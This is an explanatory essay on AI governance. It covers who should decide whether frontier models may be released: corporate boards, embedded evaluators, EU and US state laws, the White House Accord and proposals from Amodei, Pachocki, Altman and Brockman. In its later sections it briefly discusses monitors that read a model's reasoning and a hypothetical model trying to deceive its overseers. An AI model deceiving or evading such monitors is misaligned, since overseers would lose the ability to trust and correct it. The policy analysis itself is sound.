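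A board can overrule the managers, but it usually learns about a model from documents that their staff prepare. It can also be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within five days after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. The board had announced no disagreement over a particular model, but directors who refuse a valuable release could face a similar revolt from staff and investors.

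### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's work. When Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators in September 2026, he asked them to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. OpenAI promised to do the same.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But US bank supervisors belong to agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. An AI evaluator can report a problem or decline to vouch for a model, but the company decides what to do.

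Even evaluators' access has fallen short of what the two companies promised. Zvi praises them for letting evaluators in, but says the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Zvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's arrangement only as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". An evaluator who has seen only part of the evidence can still be useful, provided the published findings list what the company withheld.

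A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that would require frontier developers to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent "evaluator shopping". Assignment matters more than ratings because it would stop a developer from replacing an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

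### What the laws require

European rules come closest to requiring a justification. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a model report containing "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

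The company, however, sets the criteria and decides whether its model meets them. The AI Office reads the report, but the company does not need its approval before release. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that disobeys. But the Commission has to act on its own initiative, and the model stays on sale until it does. If the company has published the model's weights, a recall would come too late, because others could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

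California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The law sets no limit on the risk and gives no official the power to approve or reject the company's reasoning. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

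A law of this kind gives companies a reason to promise little. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

New York came closer to a substantive rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company could have broken that rule by releasing a dangerous model even if it had published every document and followed every procedure. Lawmakers removed the ban in amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, and the final text, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law.

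Even the earlier version would not have required developers to justify a model's safety before releasing it. The developer would have judged its own model first. The state's attorney general would then have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, so the developer would have won if the evidence was inconclusive.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own rules or misreports what it did, which isn't possible with a published framework alone. But the auditor does not decide whether a model can be released, and a company can comply fully with its own rules even if they are weak.

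The clearest refusal so far came in June 2026, when the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable. Congress had passed no law saying what Anthropic had to show to keep the model on sale or return it to sale. A government can evidently stop a frontier model without such a law, but the developer then has no published standard to meet, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials judged the evidence well.

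### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman has cited the companies' promise in it to establish standards and best practices.

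NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If the external auditor objects to a release, the company can go ahead and risk only its reputation. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could make the accord's promises more definite, but it would have a say over releases only if a company that missed a standard had to withhold its model.

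### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed a stronger judge on 30 November, in an outline for federal legislation with five parts:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a training run, an internal deployment or a release that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public".
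3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements. It would block models that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if they posed no imminent danger.

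The second and fifth principles would each let someone block a release, but they seem to place the burden of proof on different parties. Under the second, the government blocks a model because it presents an unacceptable risk, so an official presumably has to show the risk. Under the fifth, the developer has to meet the safety requirements. If testers could not tell whether a model was dangerous, the second principle would allow its release but the fifth would not. Supporters of the strict position should therefore care most about the fifth, although Amodei leaves the thresholds and requirements to the agency.

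He also leaves "unacceptable" without a number. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group that forecasts AI development, gives an example of what a numerical rule might look like, with each company limited to less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under this limit for a year would impose a total risk of about

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

or 11.4 per cent, more than a hundred times the example limit of 0.1 per cent. The group thinks a well-run system of this kind would be ideal, but worries that risk assessment is too subjective.

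The same difficulty affects any agency with the power to block a release. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that contested judgements seem impossible to avoid with the present science of risk assessment. He still wants the government to have this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without deciding whether a safety case is sound.

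On the first principle, Zvi asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He supports the requirement but does not know how to specify a report that a determined company could not game.

The waiting period is more definite, but a company could satisfy it simply by waiting, whatever it learned in the meantime, without justifying anything. The delay would also be much shorter than Amodei wants. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use. The estimates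 depend on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development, but the mechanism is plausible.

### Pachocki's common limits

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves. He wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The logarithm of its perplexity, also called its loss, is

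−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower number means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 per cent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki warned that the company does not know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

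That warning is his best argument for a limit. If nobody can predict which dangerous ability comes next, a test for known dangers may miss it, while a limit on general ability would make developers stop and look. He proposes that developers not cross the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He also wants shared norms for attacking safety cases before a model's first use.

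Pachocki has not yet set a date or a first value for the proposed limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not name anyone who would confirm that a company had reached the milestone. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

Perplexity also fails to capture much of what makes a model capable, because it reflects only the first stage of training. Zvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed most of the progress between them, which came from later training. Companies also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so a score of 0.8 at Anthropic might not mean the same as 0.8 at OpenAI. OpenAI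 measures its score on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The exchange gives the public useful data on both companies' progress. Still, even a perfect measure of ability would only show a judge when to ask for a justification, not whether to accept it.

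### The threshold proposal from Altman and Brockman

Altman and Brockman's OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, builds on Pachocki's idea. Under their rule, developers must demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold. This is close to requiring developers to justify a model's safety, since it puts the burden on them and applies before the next step. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

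Altman and Brockman have yet to name the first limit or the judge. They also leave open what evidence would be enough to pass, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out. If a monitor catches 95 of every 100 attempts by a model to deceive its overseers, one company might call that reliable while another might want 999 in 1,000. If each can apply its own standard, the agreement lets the less careful company proceed on whatever evidence it considers enough. OpenAI supports independent evaluations and international standards, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, and Altman concedes that "the details will matter a lot".

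### Scarce experts and missed deadlines

An outside judge may not know enough to decide well. Most people who understand frontier training work for the companies that do it, and an agency paying government salaries would struggle to hire them. A slow agency would also delay useful models.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI that would make developers submit each model to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, before release. But CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the rule would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

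Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and a review takes one team six weeks. The agency would need at least three teams to do the 120 team-weeks of work each year. With one team, it could finish about eight reviews, and the other twelve models would be released unexamined once their deadlines passed. Under the requirement to justify, a model would be held back until its review was finished. That would give the companies a strong reason to support the agency's budget, but honest users would also have to wait when the agency was slow.

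The staffing problem is easier to solve because there are few companies. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. An agency also does not need to be able to build a model to reject a safety case. The developer has to explain its reasoning, and a competent reviewer can find a gap in an argument she could not have written. If no outsider can follow the argument, the agency has good grounds to reject it.

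Some opponents of an agency would leave the matter to the courts, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. Amodei wants to keep that liability but thinks it is not enough. The arithmetic supports him for the worst harms. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on his essay, puts Anthropic's value at about 1.5 trillion dollars when it listed its shares. At 10 million dollars a life, damages for 150,000 deaths would equal that value, so the company would have no additional financial reason to avoid a larger disaster.

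### Who controls the judge

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulator, often by helping to write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off.

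One checkable version of the complaint, published by Hot Air, is that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. If so, the rules would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power of the strongest ones. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Amodei says the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies, and Congress could hold him to that by setting a higher threshold.

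A captured regulator can also be too lenient. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing's own employees. It had full power to refuse certification, but it depended on Boeing to tell it when there was reason to refuse. An AI agency that relied on developers' tests could end up in the same position. To avoid this, it would need to employ its own testers, use evaluators whom the companies do not choose, and publish the reasons for its decisions.

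Le Pogam's worry about officials is also fair, and the sudden removal of Fable supports it to some extent. But the government already has that power in practice, and a law with a stated standard and a right of appeal would restrain the government more than the present arrangement does.

### China, Huang and Trump

American law cannot make a Chinese developer wait. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. OpenAI had released Astra two months earlier. If that result reflects the models' general ability, the American lead is shorter than the six to 12 months Amodei estimates, and a long review of each model could use up much of that lead.

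Zvi thinks America's lead over China is large enough for reasonable precautions, and he and Amodei favour slowing China through measures such as tighter controls on advanced chips. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to pause and negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

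The objection is also weaker against a judge of releases than against a judge of training. A company barred from selling a model to the public could still let vetted defenders or the government use it, so the country would not lose the model's abilities. Releasing a model can also help the company's rivals, who may train their own models on its answers.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, objects more to Anthropic's role than to checking models. In Paris in June 2025, he accused Amodei of believing that AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. He argued that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, and added, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." This is a reasonable complaint about companies that judge their own models, and an outside judge who could inspect a model and block its release would partly address it. Huang has a commercial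 interest, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies whose training an agency might stop.

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation altogether. Axios reported in September that he thought the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A president can act faster than an agency, but if the president alone decided, the farmer who has never used a chatbot would depend on one person's confidence in his own judgement, with no published standard and no reasons that anyone else could check. She has the same problem when a chief executive decides.

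Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than having someone judge whether a developer has justified its model's safety. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that they have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, whatever justification a developer offers. Any such law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
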